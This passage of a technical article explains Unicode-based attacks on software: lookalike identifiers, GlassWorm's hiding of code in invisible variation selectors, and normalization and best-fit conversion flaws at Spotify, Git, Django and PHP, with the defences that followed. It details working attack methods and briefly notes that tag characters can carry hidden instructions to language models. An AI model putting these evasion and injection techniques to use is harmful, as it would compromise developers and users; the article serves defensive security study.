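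One distinctive letter anywhere in the crate's names turns off this warning for the whole script. A project that uses Russian names therefore depends mainly on `confusable_idents`, which warns only when both lookalike names are in the crate. The Unicode Consortium describes a C project where this requirement would matter. One file defines functions with the names of the standard functions `isspace` and `exp`, spelled entirely in Cyrillic letters, and another file calls the real `isspace`. Comparing all the names in the project would reveal the two versions of `isspace` but miss the fake `exp`, because the project never uses the real one.

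A compiler could find both by comparing each name with every other name visible at that point, including names from libraries. This would also avoid warnings about similar variables in unrelated functions. Rust's *non-ascii-idents*, the design document for these features, envisaged warnings about imported items, but the lint now covers only names within a crate. The Consortium thinks the narrower check is unlikely to cause trouble in real projects, because anyone who uses a library function has to write its name in the code.

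The Consortium noted in 2024 that rustc does not use the bidirectional comparison, so rustc also misses the pair of names with the alef and the digit 1. None of the four lints examines strings. Urban gives a C++ example in which two functions with lookalike names compare their input with lookalike versions of the word "check". A lint for names could find the lookalike function names but not the lookalike strings.

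### Other compilers and the C++ proposal

Rust was unusual in having these checks before Trojan Source. Urban wrote in December 2022 that only Rust, Java and cperl, a variant of Perl, followed Unicode's security guidelines for names. The claim about Java is doubtful. The Java compiler that Boucher and Anderson tested accepted both versions of `sayHello` without a warning, even though one mixed Latin and Cyrillic letters in a single word.

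Elsewhere, Urban found mostly optional or unfinished checks:

- For GCC, there was a proposed patch with a warning called `-Whomoglyph`. It calculates the skeleton of each new name and warns if a different name already has that skeleton.
- Developers of clang-tidy had tried a similar method, which Urban called fairly unsuccessful so far.
- Go programmers could run an independent lint called glyphcheck.
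- Python had experimented with an optional check for confusable names. Python also treats some names that look different as the same variable, which is a separate problem.

Urban's proposal, D2528, asked the C++ committee to adopt Unicode's security rules in C++26, preferably by making code that broke them formally invalid. It favoured restricting which scripts may occur together over using skeletons. Names could combine Latin with one other common script, but not with Cyrillic, and with Greek only where the Greek letters had no Latin lookalikes. Urban argued that this was much faster because the compiler usually needs only one lookup for each character. By his count, the GCC patch needs three table lookups for each name and also has to split accented letters.

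Urban's best argument is that the committee could restrict names in other scripts with little disruption, because GCC had only recently begun to accept them and few C++ programmers depended on them. Later restrictions would break more code. An earlier proposal, P1949, had rejected the security rules as too hard to implement, and Urban answered that he had already implemented them in a library.

But Urban's rules would forbid some legitimate names. A Russian developer, for example, might call a web request `HTTPЗапрос`, which combines an English abbreviation with a Russian noun and which nobody would mistake for an English name. The rules would also exclude living scripts such as Cherokee and Javanese. The Unicode Consortium advises against applying the ordinary test for mixed scripts directly to names in programs, because such names often mix scripts for good reason. It recommends a narrower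 test that looks at parts of a name separately.

The Consortium also disagrees about where the check belongs, arguing that lookalikes matter only when a person reads the code and that a compiler working on machine-generated code should not have to apply complicated rules about appearance. It prefers warnings from compilers, lints and editors. Warnings seem the better choice for lookalikes, because the data change between Unicode versions and contain many doubtful pairs. If lookalikes were errors, a program that was valid one year could become invalid the next. Rust's developers likewise warn that existing code may stop compiling if a project turns their lints into errors.

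There is also little evidence of attacks that would justify a stricter rule. Urban himself wrote that the practical problems were not severe and that none had appeared in the years when Clang accepted such names. This is weak evidence, since a successful lookalike is hard to notice. The large 2021 searches of GitHub and crates.io do not settle the question either, because both looked for direction controls rather than confusable names.

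### Whether names should be limited to ASCII

Some languages allow only ASCII in names, which rules out lookalike letters from other scripts. Urban mentions Zig and J. A Rust project can do the same by adding `#![forbid(non_ascii_idents)]` to its main file. Rust's design document says that the Rust project's own code will use ASCII names and English, and it recommends the same for open-source crates. It makes an exception where the subject benefits from other characters and the users are comfortable with them, as with mathematics or a library for handling Russian passports. Private projects may use any script.

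This is a sensible division. A project with contributors from many countries gets a simple rule that everyone can check, and it loses almost nothing if its names are already in English. The rule still allows some lookalikes, such as the one in paypaI.com, but it removes the many that come from other alphabets. If a programming language imposed the rule on everyone, people who work in Russian or Hindi would have to translate or transliterate their terms even when no outsider would read the code.

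Scientists also have a reason to want non-ASCII characters in names. Urban quotes C++ code for a fluid equation that uses the Greek letters ε, σ and ω so that the program resembles the written formula. He objects that a reader cannot tell by sight whether every letter is Greek. The Unicode Consortium nevertheless recommends that general-purpose languages allow additional mathematical characters in names, because they make scientific programs easier to read. These characters are not on the Consortium's list for secure names, so a language that follows the recommendation may need a way to turn off warnings about them. Rustc warns by default even about a constant named `µ`, the micro sign.

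People who program in non-Latin scripts also need lookalike checks most, because they can create lookalikes by accident. The Consortium describes a Russian programmer who wants to define a class called `HTTPОтвет` ("HTTP response"). She types "HTTPOtwe" before she notices that the keyboard is still set to Latin letters. She deletes "twe", switches the keyboard and finishes the word, but leaves the Latin O because it looks right. When she later types the name with a Cyrillic О, the compiler reports that no such class exists.

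So many Cyrillic letters have Latin lookalikes that she would probably turn off an editor feature that marked every ambiguous letter. A comparison of skeletons would report only the two conflicting names. The Consortium advises running this comparison in the editor or during compilation, because a check that runs only after a successful compilation would never reach this error. The same accident can happen in a project that uses only English names. A programmer who has just written a comment in Russian may start the name `XMLDocument` with a Cyrillic Х and М, and there the ASCII-only rule would catch the mistake at once.

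## GlassWorm and code stored in invisible characters

A careful reader with the right font may notice a lookalike letter, but an invisible character doesn't show on the screen. In 2025 criminals began storing whole programs in invisible characters, inside source files that seemed to contain only an empty string. Their best-known campaign, GlassWorm, spread through code editor add-ons, packages in public software libraries and GitHub projects.

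### Characters that draw nothing

Unicode includes invisible characters because many writing systems need instructions about how to break, join or shape the visible ones.

| Characters | Code points | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Marks where a line may break in scripts such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put spaces between words |
| Zero-width non-joiner | U+200C | Keeps two letters from joining, as Persian spelling requires inside many words |
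| Zero-width joiner | U+200D | Asks for a joined form, and combines several emoji into one, such as a family |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Choose a form of the character before them, such as a red heart emoji instead of a plain heart symbol, or a variant of a Chinese character in a Japanese surname |
| Tag characters | U+E0020 to U+E007F | Spell out a region's code after a black flag emoji, which produces the flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
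| Hangul fillers | U+115F, U+1160, U+3164 and U+FFA0 | Take the place of a missing consonant or vowel in a Korean syllable |

Software that deleted all of these invisible characters would misspell Persian and break emoji, so most programs let them through. Attackers exploit this in email as well as in code. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) describes a campaign that sent up to 2.37 million weekday emails with tag characters inside financial words. Recipients saw ordinary words, but a filter searching for those words would not find them. Tag characters can also carry hidden instructions to language models.

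### Split comments and invisible names

A single invisible character can change what a program does if it separates two characters that belong together. Consider these four lines of C:

```c
/* only administrators may continue */
if (!isAdmin) return;
/* delete the account */
deleteAccount();
```

Suppose a zero-width space stands between the star and the slash at the end of the first line. The comment still looks closed on the screen, but the compiler recognises an end marker only when the two characters are adjacent, so it skips everything up to the real one on the third line. The check for administrators becomes part of the comment, and the program deletes the account for anyone. An editor that colours comments would probably colour the second line as a comment. GCC also has an optional warning for a comment that contains another `/*`, as this one does.

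In November 2021, a few days after the Trojan Source disclosure, Wolfgang Ettlinger of the security company Certitude demonstrated a different way to hide malicious code in JavaScript. The language accepts letters from any script in variable names, and Unicode classes the invisible Hangul filler, U+3164, as a letter. Ettlinger wrote a server program that read two settings from each web request: a visible one called `timeout` and, after a comma, one whose name was the filler. The program later ran a list of commands that ended with the invisible variable. A reader saw only two stray commas, which JavaScript allows, but anyone who knew the invisible name could send the server a command to run.

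Neither method hides much, because the rest of the malicious program is still ordinary text. In October 2024 the programmer Martin Kleppe published a way to hide the whole program. His encoding uses two Hangul fillers as the binary digits 0 and 1, so each letter of the hidden program takes eight invisible characters. Juniper Threat Labs found a refined version in a phishing attack on affiliates of a large American political action committee in early January 2025.

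### One selector for each byte

GlassWorm's encoding needs only one invisible character for each byte, because the two ranges of variation selectors it uses contain 256 characters, one for each value a byte can have. The 16 selectors from U+FE00 to U+FE0F stand for the values 0 to 15, and the 240 from U+E0100 to U+E01EF stand for 16 to 255.

| Byte to hide | Calculation | Selector |
|---|---|---|
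| 10, a line break | 10 is A in base 16; add it to U+FE00 | U+FE0A |
| 65, the letter A | 65 − 16 = 49, which is 31 in base 16; add it to U+E0100 | U+E0131 |
| 255, the highest value | 255 − 16 = 239, which is EF in base 16; add it to U+E0100 | U+E01EF |

A decoder recovers the text by reversing the same arithmetic. Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* decodes the start of a real sample, where the first hidden character, U+E0154, stands for 100, the character code for the letter d.

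JavaScript treats the selectors that GlassWorm hides in a string as data and does not execute them. Koi Security, the company that named GlassWorm, was therefore misleading when it wrote in Koi (2025) that the hidden characters execute as JavaScript. The attack also needs two visible pieces of code: a decoder that turns the selectors back into text, and a call that runs the text as a program, usually JavaScript's `eval` function. In the GitHub samples, both are on one line at the end of a file, and only the contents of a pair of quotation marks are invisible.

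A reader could learn less from the visible code in the editor extensions. Endor Labs found that the extension used a readable JavaScript file as its decoder on macOS, but on Windows and Linux it used a compiled module that a reviewer could not simply read. The call to `eval` was still visible.

The hidden text also makes the file larger. The sample Endor Labs examined has 6,492 invisible characters, which decode to Base64, a format that writes any data in 64 common characters. Every selector in this sample takes four bytes in UTF-8, so an apparently empty string occupies almost 26,000 bytes. Base64 turns three bytes into four characters, so the script inside is less than 4,900 bytes. A hex editor makes the hidden bytes immediately visible because it displays a file's bytes as numbers.

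The hidden characters are variation selectors, but many reports call them "Private Use" characters. The mistake goes back at least to *You're Invited*, an early analysis by Eriksen at the security company Aikido. His colleague Makari repeats it in *The Return of the Invisible Threat*, although the decoder he prints looks only for the two ranges of variation selectors. Unicode leaves Private Use characters, whose main range is U+E000 to U+F8FF, without a meaning so that companies and font makers can assign their own, while variation selectors have official names and a defined purpose. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* correctly lists the two separately. A scanner that searched only for Private Use characters would miss GlassWorm and raise false alarms about fonts that use those characters for icons.

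### From a test package to hundreds of repositories

Aikido's researchers found the encoding in March 2025 on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. Veracode's *Sophisticated NPM Attack Leveraging Unicode Steganography and Google Calendar C2* dates the package, os-info-checker-es6, to 19 March, when five versions appeared. According to Eriksen, the hidden text only printed the word "Check". Four other packages listed the package as a dependency but never used its decoder. A version from 7 May contained a much longer hidden script that would download more code, but someone had disabled the line that ran it, so the attackers seem to have been testing.

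The campaign that Koi named GlassWorm appeared on Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's registry of extensions for Visual Studio Code and related editors. Truesec's *GlassWorm* reports that attackers compromised seven extensions on 17 October 2025 and that ten were distributing the malware two days later. The hidden script read a server's address from a note attached to a transaction on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger whose entries nobody can edit. It then downloaded programs that stole passwords, cryptocurrency and the credentials developers use to publish on GitHub, npm and Open VSX. The last program let the attackers control the computer remotely and route their traffic through it.

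By 31 October the same kind of code was on GitHub. Makari learned of it from a developer whose projects had received changes that appeared to come from him. Each change contained plausible edits, such as small bug fixes in the project's style, and ended with the malicious line. Makari suspects that the attackers used a language model to write the edits. The committer's email address, "null", revealed that the changes were fake.

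Three more Open VSX extensions with invisible code followed on 6 November. The attackers then temporarily abandoned the technique. Koi found compiled Rust programs in the 22 November wave and encrypted JavaScript, aimed at Apple computers, in the 19 December wave. The invisible characters returned in the largest wave so far. Makari (2026), in *Glassworm Is Back*, counted at least 151 affected GitHub repositories, which the attackers appear to have changed between 3 and 9 March 2026. On 12 March the technique also appeared in two npm packages and an extension on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code marketplace. Two previously clean packages with about 135,000 monthly downloads were infected by 16 March, according to Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it*.

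On 26 May 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, cut the attackers off from the infected machines. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) explains that the malware had four ways to find its instructions: Solana, a file-sharing network, the titles of Google Calendar events and direct connections to servers. The partners had to block all four at the same time, because any one left open would have let the attackers restore the others. ThreatCluster, a site that collects security reports, lists GlassWorm activity on 23 July, so the takedown may not have ended the campaign.

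### What the numbers count

A widely repeated figure for October 2025 puts total downloads of the affected extensions at 35,800. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* gives just over 10,700 downloads for the seven extensions compromised on 17 October. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) confirms that attackers published malicious extensions but says, without giving another figure, that 35,800 overstates the number of people affected, because bots and the attackers' efforts to make the extensions look popular inflated the downloads.

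In November, Koi also treated downloads as victims, describing the 9,700 combined downloads of the three new extensions as "approximately 10,000 additional infections". It had much better evidence for a smaller number of victims, because its researchers obtained a partial list from an unprotected page on the attackers' server. The list included dozens of developers and organisations and a government body in the Middle East. These victims are real, but the total can't be reliably estimated from the list.

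Makari's count of 151 has a firmer basis because it is the number of repositories in which GitHub's code search found the visible decoder. He considers it too low because many affected repositories had already disappeared. The search could also have matched a few copies that researchers made for study. CrowdStrike later put the number of poisoned repositories at more than 300 for the whole campaign.

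The higher totals for March 2026 include code without invisible characters. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* arrives at "433+" by adding the findings of several companies:

| Where | Reported number | How the attackers hid the code |
|---|---|---|
| Python projects on GitHub | 200+ | Compressed and scrambled text, which is visible |
| JavaScript and TypeScript projects on GitHub | 151+ | Variation selectors |
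| Editor extensions | 72 | Variation selectors in the one extension that OpenSourceMalware describes |
| npm packages | 10+ | Variation selectors |

The same article estimates that one popular project could have led to 146 infected machines, assuming that a tenth of the 1,460 people who had starred it on GitHub downloaded the bad version. This is a guess, because a star is only a bookmark.

### Whether GlassWorm is a worm

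Koi called GlassWorm the first self-propagating worm to target Visual Studio Code extensions, and many news reports repeated the claim. The Eclipse Foundation objected that it was not a self-replicating worm in the traditional sense, because it stole credentials that could help the attackers reach more projects but did not spread between systems by itself. The Foundation also traced the October extensions to publishing tokens, a kind of password, that developers had accidentally exposed in public repositories. If so, the first victims on Open VSX were not infected through an earlier victim.

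The Foundation declared the incident closed on 21 October. After the November wave, Koi responded that the attackers were using stolen GitHub credentials to infect more repositories, which it considered proof that GlassWorm was a worm. MITRE ATT&CK's *GlassWorm* (2026) also uses the word "worm". CrowdStrike confirms that credentials from earlier infections enabled later ones, but it attributes the spread to the operators and calls the network of infected machines a botnet.

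Both sides are partly right. GlassWorm spread from victim to victim through stolen credentials, and the Foundation closed the case too quickly. But the evidence does not show that the malware published infected code without a person's help, which is what "self-propagating" normally means. The distinction matters because revoking stolen credentials stops either kind of spread, but a truly automatic worm would leave far less time to do it.

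### How the waves are connected

The decoder is weak evidence that one group was behind all the waves, because security companies have published it in full and anyone can copy it. Shared infrastructure is stronger evidence. The November extensions used the same servers as the October ones, and the December wave used a server from the 22 November wave. OpenSourceMalware decoded the GitHub and npm samples of March 2026 and found the Solana address that Koi had listed in December. It also found this address in other companies' reports on the Python projects and the extensions. Competing criminals are unlikely to let their malware take instructions from the same address.

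The link to the npm package of March 2025 is less certain. Makari includes the package in his history of the campaign, and it resembles GlassWorm in more than its encoding. Like GlassWorm, its script read an address from the title of a Google Calendar event and took a decryption key from the headers of the server's reply. Endor Labs found that on 23 March 2025, four days after the package appeared, someone uploaded the compiled decoders from the October extensions to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. But Endor Labs thinks these decoders were probably existing tools, in which case another group could have used them.

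CrowdStrike believes the criminals are likely based in Russia. The malware shuts down on computers that seem to be in Russia or some neighbouring countries, and its code contains comments in Russian. CrowdStrike acknowledges that attackers can copy such a location check and that an AI tool might have written the comments.

### Which checks caught the hidden code

The defences that followed Trojan Source did not help against GlassWorm. They check for the nine direction controls, which do not include variation selectors because those do not change the order of text. Lints for lookalike names would not have worked either, because GlassWorm keeps its code in a string. In May, GitHub (2025) announced a warning about hidden Unicode text, but in October Makari reported that neither GitHub's website nor Visual Studio Code showed any sign of the malicious strings.

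In March 2025 Aikido's scanner caught os-info-checker-es6 with an ordinary check, which flagged the package because it decoded a string and passed the result to `eval`. Eriksen's team saw only a vertical bar where the input should have been and found the invisible characters later, when they copied the code into another editor. Any project can adopt a similar rule. ESLint, a common JavaScript linter, has an optional one that reports every use of `eval`. Such rules produce some false alarms, and an attacker can run text as code in other ways, but legitimate programs seldom need to run a string they have just decoded.

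Scanners can also search for the selectors themselves. Snyk's *Defending Against Glassworm* recommends anti-trojan-source, a free tool with a list of 277 suspicious characters, 256 of which are the variation selectors. The tool also flags all characters in Unicode's "format" and "control" categories, which Snyk presents as protection against characters not on the list. The category check alone would have missed GlassWorm's variation selectors, because Unicode classifies them with accents and other combining marks, so the tool needs the list to catch them.

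A tool that reports every selector will also report every red heart emoji in a string, and developers may soon turn it off. Reporting only runs of two or more selectors avoids most of these false alarms, because in ordinary text each selector follows a visible character and a second one in a row has no use. This rule would allow emoji and Japanese names but catch a string of 6,492 selectors. An attacker could evade it by putting a visible character before each selector, but then the string would no longer look empty.

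The registries had the best opportunity to apply such a rule, since every extension and package passes through them. In October 2025 the Eclipse Foundation announced that Open VSX would scan extensions at publication and shorten the lifetimes of publishing tokens. ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* reported that the same hiding technique still got past Open VSX's security checks in November. Running an extension to see what it does can also miss malicious code. Koi discovered the first wave because an extension called CodeJoy behaved abnormally, but the December version waited 15 minutes before doing anything harmful, and most automated tests stop after about five.

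Invisible code is hard for reviewers to spot, and CrowdStrike says the attackers on GitHub also bypassed review by using stolen credentials to force their changes directly into the projects' main branches. Requiring a second person's approval for every change would have forced a review, where someone might have questioned the visible `eval`. Justin Cappos, who studies the security of software supply chains at New York University, told Scientific American that it would be shortsighted to blame the maintainers and that the tools need to improve. A registry or code host can reject long runs of selectors with almost no effect on legitimate users. The attackers' switch to Rust and encrypted JavaScript suggests that they would then hide their code in other ways, so checks on `eval` and on an extension's behaviour would still be necessary.

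## Strings that change between the check and the use

GlassWorm's invisible characters stay in the file, where a scanner can find them. A scan gives less protection if other software changes the text afterwards, as most software does at some point. Programs convert strings to compare names ignoring capitalization, to standardize accented letters, or to pass text to older software. A program that checks a string before such a conversion may then use a string that has not been checked.

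### Normalization, case folding and best-fit conversion

Unicode can represent é either as one character, U+00E9, or as the letter e followed by a combining accent, U+0301. The two versions should look and behave exactly alike, but software that compares bytes will treat them as different. Normalization converts both to the same form. Whistler (2025), in *Unicode Normalization Forms*, describes four forms:

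| Form | é, in either version | The ligature ﬁ, U+FB01 | The full-width letter Ａ, U+FF21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | One character, U+00E9 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| NFD | e and a combining accent | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| NFKC | One character, U+00E9 | f and i | Ordinary A |
| NFKD | e and a combining accent | f and i | Ordinary A |

The algorithm splits each character into its parts and puts the accents in a fixed order. The two C forms then recombine letters and accents where they can. The K stands for compatibility, a looser equivalence between characters that may look different, such as a full-width letter from East Asian text and its ordinary version. NFKC and NFKD lose information, for example by turning i⁹ into i9, and Whistler warns against applying them blindly to arbitrary text. All four forms leave ASCII text unchanged.

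Case folding removes the difference between capital and small letters so that a program can compare names. Programmers often just convert both names to lower case or both to upper case, but the two methods can give different results. *Let's talk about usernames*, an article for web developers, gives the example of StraßburgJoe and StrassburgJoe, which differ in lower case but match in upper case because ß becomes SS.

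Older Windows programs use a code page, a table of the characters for one group of languages. If text passed to such a program contains a character missing from its code page, Windows may substitute a similar one, a feature called best-fit conversion. *WorstFit* (Tsai and Splitline, 2025) gives the example of the infinity sign, which becomes the digit 8 on Western European systems. The result depends on the computer's settings. The yen sign becomes a backslash on the Japanese code page and a Y on the Central European one, and stays the same on most others.

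### Checking one string and using another

The fault occurs when a program checks a string and then uses a converted version of it. *HostSplit* (Birch, 2019) shows how this can happen with a web address. The single character ℀, an abbreviation of "account of", normalizes to the ASCII characters `a/c`. Suppose a program connects only to hosts whose names end in `example.com`, and someone enters `evil.c℀.example.com`. The name passes the check, but the conversion turns it into `evil.ca/c.example.com`. Because a slash marks the end of a host name, the program connects to `evil.ca`.

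The program could have prevented this by checking *f*(*s*). But if another part of the system converts the string again, it will use *f*(*f*(*s*)). This does no harm if *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*), a property called idempotence. Converting to lower case is idempotent, since a second conversion changes nothing.

Two idempotent steps can combine into a conversion that is not idempotent. Suppose *f* converts a string to lower case and then applies NFKC. The raised capital ᴮ (U+1D2E) has no lower-case version, so the first step leaves it unchanged and the second turns it into an ordinary capital B. Applying *f* again turns the B into b, so the result depends on how many times the system has converted the string.

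### Spotify's usernames

A conversion that behaved like this let people take over accounts at the music streaming service Spotify, whose engineers described the incident in 2013, some years after it happened. A user wrote on the support forum that he and a friend could hijack accounts. The forum manager challenged him to take over the manager's own account, and within minutes it had a new playlist and a new password.

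Spotify converted each username to a canonical form, so that BigBird and bigbird counted as the same name. When someone registered, the system checked that no other account had the same canonical name. Spotify explains the attack with an invented victim called bigbird:

| Attacker's action | Times the system converts the name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registers as ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ | Once | BIGBIRD, which no other account has |
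| Asks for a password reset | Once | BIGBIRD, so the link goes to the attacker's email address |
| Opens the link and chooses a password | Twice | bigbird, so the victim's account gets the new password |

The conversion came from Twisted, a Python library, and followed a draft standard for names in chat systems. The standard guaranteed idempotence only for characters in Unicode 3.2, and the raised capitals were added later. Twisted relied on a Python module that raised an error for newer characters in Python 2.4 but accepted them in Python 2.5. Upgrading Python therefore introduced the flaw, and rereading Spotify's own code would not have revealed it.

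Spotify stopped registrations and reopened them a few hours later with a temporary rule that a new name must equal its own canonical form. This was safe but would have rejected even BigBird. The permanent fix converts each name to canonical form twice and rejects the name if the results differ. Two conversions are enough, because if the second changes nothing, a third won't either. The fix left ordinary canonical names unchanged, which mattered because several databases used them. Spotify then found the handful of hijacked accounts by looking for incorrect canonical names.

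### Git's check for ".git"

Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code, keeps its settings for each project in a folder called `.git`. Some settings make Git run commands, so Git must not let a downloaded project supply its own `.git` folder. Until December 2014, Git checked for this by comparing each name in a project with the exact string `.git`.

The HFS+ file system on Apple computers compared names more loosely than Git did, ignoring capitalization and some invisible characters. If an attacker put a zero-width non-joiner inside the name `.git`, Git accepted it as a different name, but the file system treated it as the real `.git` folder. According to GitHub's *Vulnerability announced* (2014), such names let an attacker overwrite Git's settings when someone copied the project, and so run any command on that person's computer. Windows had similar problems with capitalization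 and with `git~1`, an automatic short name for the folder.

This attack worked without any program rewriting the name, because Git and the file system used different rules to decide which names were equal. In a technical note quoted by Pendleton (2015) in *More thoughts on CVE-2014-9390*, Apple explains its rule by saying that Unicode requires software to skip certain formatting characters when it compares strings.

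Hamano (2014), in *[ANNOUNCE] Git v2.2.1 (and updates to older maintenance tracks)*, announced the fix on 18 December. The new code, in Git's *Sync with v2.1.4*, skips 16 invisible characters, converts the rest to lower case and compares the result with `.git`. Five of the 16 are among the nine direction controls used in Trojan Source. A comment in the code describes it as only a partial copy of the HFS+ comparison, just sufficient to recognize one name. The check has to respect "the filesystem's idea of when two paths are equal", according to Git's *read-cache*, the note on a related change.

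Git rejects these names by default only on Macs, because other systems treat them as ordinary names. But a Linux server can pass a malicious project to a Mac user, so Git's `fsck` command also checks for the names on every system and lets servers refuse them. This check inconveniences few users, since almost nobody has a legitimate reason to hide an invisible character in `.git`. GitHub also blocked such uploads and scanned all its existing projects.

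A partial copy of another program's rules needs maintenance. In *ObjectChecker*, Sohn added the same 16 characters to JGit, a separate version of Git written in Java. Ubuntu's *CVE-2014-9390* notes that Git's developers later had to fix a minor bug in their filter.

### Django's password resets

The flaw that Django (2019) fixed as CVE-2019-19844 also involved two definitions of equality. Django, a Python framework for building websites, includes a form for resetting forgotten passwords. The form searched for an account that matched the email address the user typed, ignoring capitalization, and then sent the reset link to the typed address.

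Two different addresses can become the same when a database changes their case. The ordinary i and the Turkish dotless ı, for example, share the capital I, so both `mike` and `mıke` become `MIKE` in upper case. An attacker who knew a user's address and could receive mail at such a variant could enter the variant in the form. The database would find the user's account, and Django would send the link to the attacker.

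Django's form now compares the addresses a second time with a stricter method that Unicode recommends for identifiers, and it sends the link to the address stored with the account. Using the stored address gives the stronger protection, because the link still goes to the account's owner if an unforeseen pair of addresses passes the comparison.

Django released the fix without its usual advance notice because the technique was already public. Simon Charette, who reported the flaw, had read about a similar one at GitHub.

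### WorstFit

Tsai and Splitline discovered the dangers of best-fit conversion while examining an old repair to PHP, a language for websites. In 2012, attackers found they could pass command-line options to PHP by putting them in a web address. PHP's developers added a check that ignored such text if it started with a dash. Twelve years later, Tsai and Splitline got past the check with a soft hyphen, U+00AD, which marks a place where a word may break. The soft hyphen is not a dash, so the text passed. On computers with Chinese or Japanese code pages, Windows' best-fit conversion then changed it to a dash, and PHP applied the option. An attacker could use this flaw, CVE-2024-4577, to take control of the server.

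The same conversion can defeat the standard protection for commands. When one Windows program starts another, it passes the whole command line as a single string, and the second program splits the string into arguments at the spaces. Quotation marks keep an argument with spaces together. A careful programmer therefore uses a library function that puts quotation marks around a user's text and neutralizes any inside it. Suppose the text contains two full-width quotation marks, U+FF02:

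| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The user's text, meant as one argument | `blue＂ ＂green` |
| After the library function adds ordinary quotation marks | `"blue＂ ＂green"` |
| After best-fit conversion in the second program | `"blue" "green"` |

The library function leaves full-width quotation marks unchanged because they have no special meaning. Best-fit conversion then turns them into ordinary quotation marks, so the second program receives two arguments instead of one. If that program has an option that runs other software, an attacker can use the extra argument to set that option. Japanese and Korean code pages do not convert these quotation marks, but they turn the yen and won signs into backslashes, which can also defeat the library function's protection.

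The fix is for the second program to read its command line through the Unicode version of the Windows function, which avoids the conversion. Tsai and Splitline reported fourteen affected programs. Four reports led to CVE identifiers, including one for Microsoft Excel, and five ended in a refusal to fix the problem. Microsoft rejected the Excel report twice before accepting it.

Several developers argued that a program that puts a stranger's text into a command is already insecure. The developer of curl, a common download tool, said the conversion was a Windows feature and curl was a victim of it. Tsai and Splitline reply that web applications can hardly avoid handling users' text. They add that the fault is easy to miss because a C program with an ordinary `main` function uses the older Windows functions even if the programmer never calls them. Moving such a program off those functions means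 rewriting how it handles arguments.

The attack does need a second program, as Microsoft argues, but the first program's author has no good remedy. That author has already used the recommended protection and can't know which code page the computer uses or how the second program reads its arguments. The second program's author controls the conversion and can fix it. Microsoft's own edition of curl shows that this is feasible, because it uses the Unicode function and is not affected. A Windows option that makes UTF-8 the code page for older programs would remove the problem for a whole computer, but Microsoft still labelled it a beta feature in January 2025.

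### A program that changes when its compiler does

Missing conversions also cause trouble, but adding one later can break a working program. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a program that prints documents and counts their lines. The program has two variables that both appear as `lignes_imprimées`, French for "lines printed". The first is at the start of the program and holds the total for all documents. Its name spells é as two characters, e and an accent. The second is inside the loop that handles each document and holds that document's line count. Its name spells é as one character.

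A compiler that does not normalize names sees two variables, and the program works correctly. A compiler that normalizes them sees the same name twice, so inside the loop the name refers only to the inner variable. Each printed line then adds 1 to the document's count instead of the total. With one document of three lines and another of five, the output would be:

| | Without normalization | With normalization |
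|---|---|---|
| First document | 3 | 6 |
| Second document | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 0 |

The same source file compiles under both the old and new compilers but produces different programs, so a reviewer who approved the old program has not approved the new one. The Consortium advises that compilers warn about names that are different under the old rules but equal under the new ones. Comparing skeletons, the method for finding lookalike names, would also catch this pair.

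An editor can cause a similar change. During the debate on non-English names in Python, Ruohonen (2007), in *PEP*, pointed out that if an editor normalizes a file when saving it, the program's strings may change without the programmer noticing. He suggested that Python convert the whole file to NFC.

### Names in Python

Python converts only names, and it uses NFKC, although the Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for case-sensitive languages. Python's documentation gives the example of `fiⁿₐˡᵢᶻₐᵗᵢᵒₙ`, which Python treats as the same name as `finalization`. Two names that look different can therefore refer to one variable, which is the opposite of the problem with lookalike letters.

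Python converts names when it parses code but does not convert strings when it compares them. In a test that Alex (2021) quoted on a Python mailing list, the string "print" in decorative letters was not equal to the ordinary string "print", but Python still called the `print` function when it ran the decorative version as code.

A scanner that looks for dangerous functions by searching a Python file for ASCII text such as `eval` would miss the same name in decorative letters, which Python would run as `eval`. To catch it, the scanner has to apply NFKC normalization to names exactly as Python does. Ruff, a Python linter, copies Python's conversion for this reason. It converts only names with non-ASCII characters, because NFKC doesn't change ASCII names and the conversion is slow.

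### Convert once, then check and use the result

These cases suggest that a program should convert the string *s* once, to *u* = *f*(*s*), and then both check and use *u*, so that nothing can change between the check and the use. The same rule applies to a command that waits for a person's approval. The program can still keep the original *s* for display, so that a user called BigBird does not lose the capitals.

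Joining two normalized strings can produce a string that is not normalized. For example, if one string ends in e and the next starts with a combining acute accent, NFC turns the two characters into é once the strings are joined. A program that builds a file path or a command from several pieces should therefore join the pieces before normalizing and checking the result.

The rule fails if a later component applies a different conversion, *g*, because *g*(*u*) may differ from *u* even if *f* is idempotent. Even if PHP had normalized the web address perfectly, Windows would still have changed the soft hyphen. The same conversion can also give different results in two components that use different versions of Unicode. Whistler notes that if older software normalizes text containing characters it does not support, the result may not count as normalized in newer software.

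If the programmer knows what *g* does, the program can calculate *g*(*u*) in advance and reject the string if the result is dangerous, as Git does for Apple's file system. The program can also stop using the string once it has found what the string refers to. Django now uses the address stored in the account, and Spotify could have tied each reset link to an account number instead of a name.

If *g* is unknown, the program can restrict input to characters that conversions rarely change, such as lowercase ASCII letters and digits. Normalization, lower-casing and best-fit conversion all leave these unchanged. This limit is reasonable for internal identifiers, but for usernames and file names it would exclude most of the world's languages. Spotify's engineers rejected an ASCII-only rule for that reason, although they expected unusual characters in usernames to cause more trouble.

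## Unicode's standard for handling source code

The Unicode Consortium responded to Trojan Source mainly by changing how editors should display code, because an editor can't refuse unusual characters the way a website can in usernames. It has to display whatever a file contains, including Hebrew and Arabic. Under the Consortium's Technical Standard #55, the programming language's grammar determines the order of the pieces of a line, and the bidirectional algorithm only arranges the characters within each piece.

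### From the disclosure to the standard

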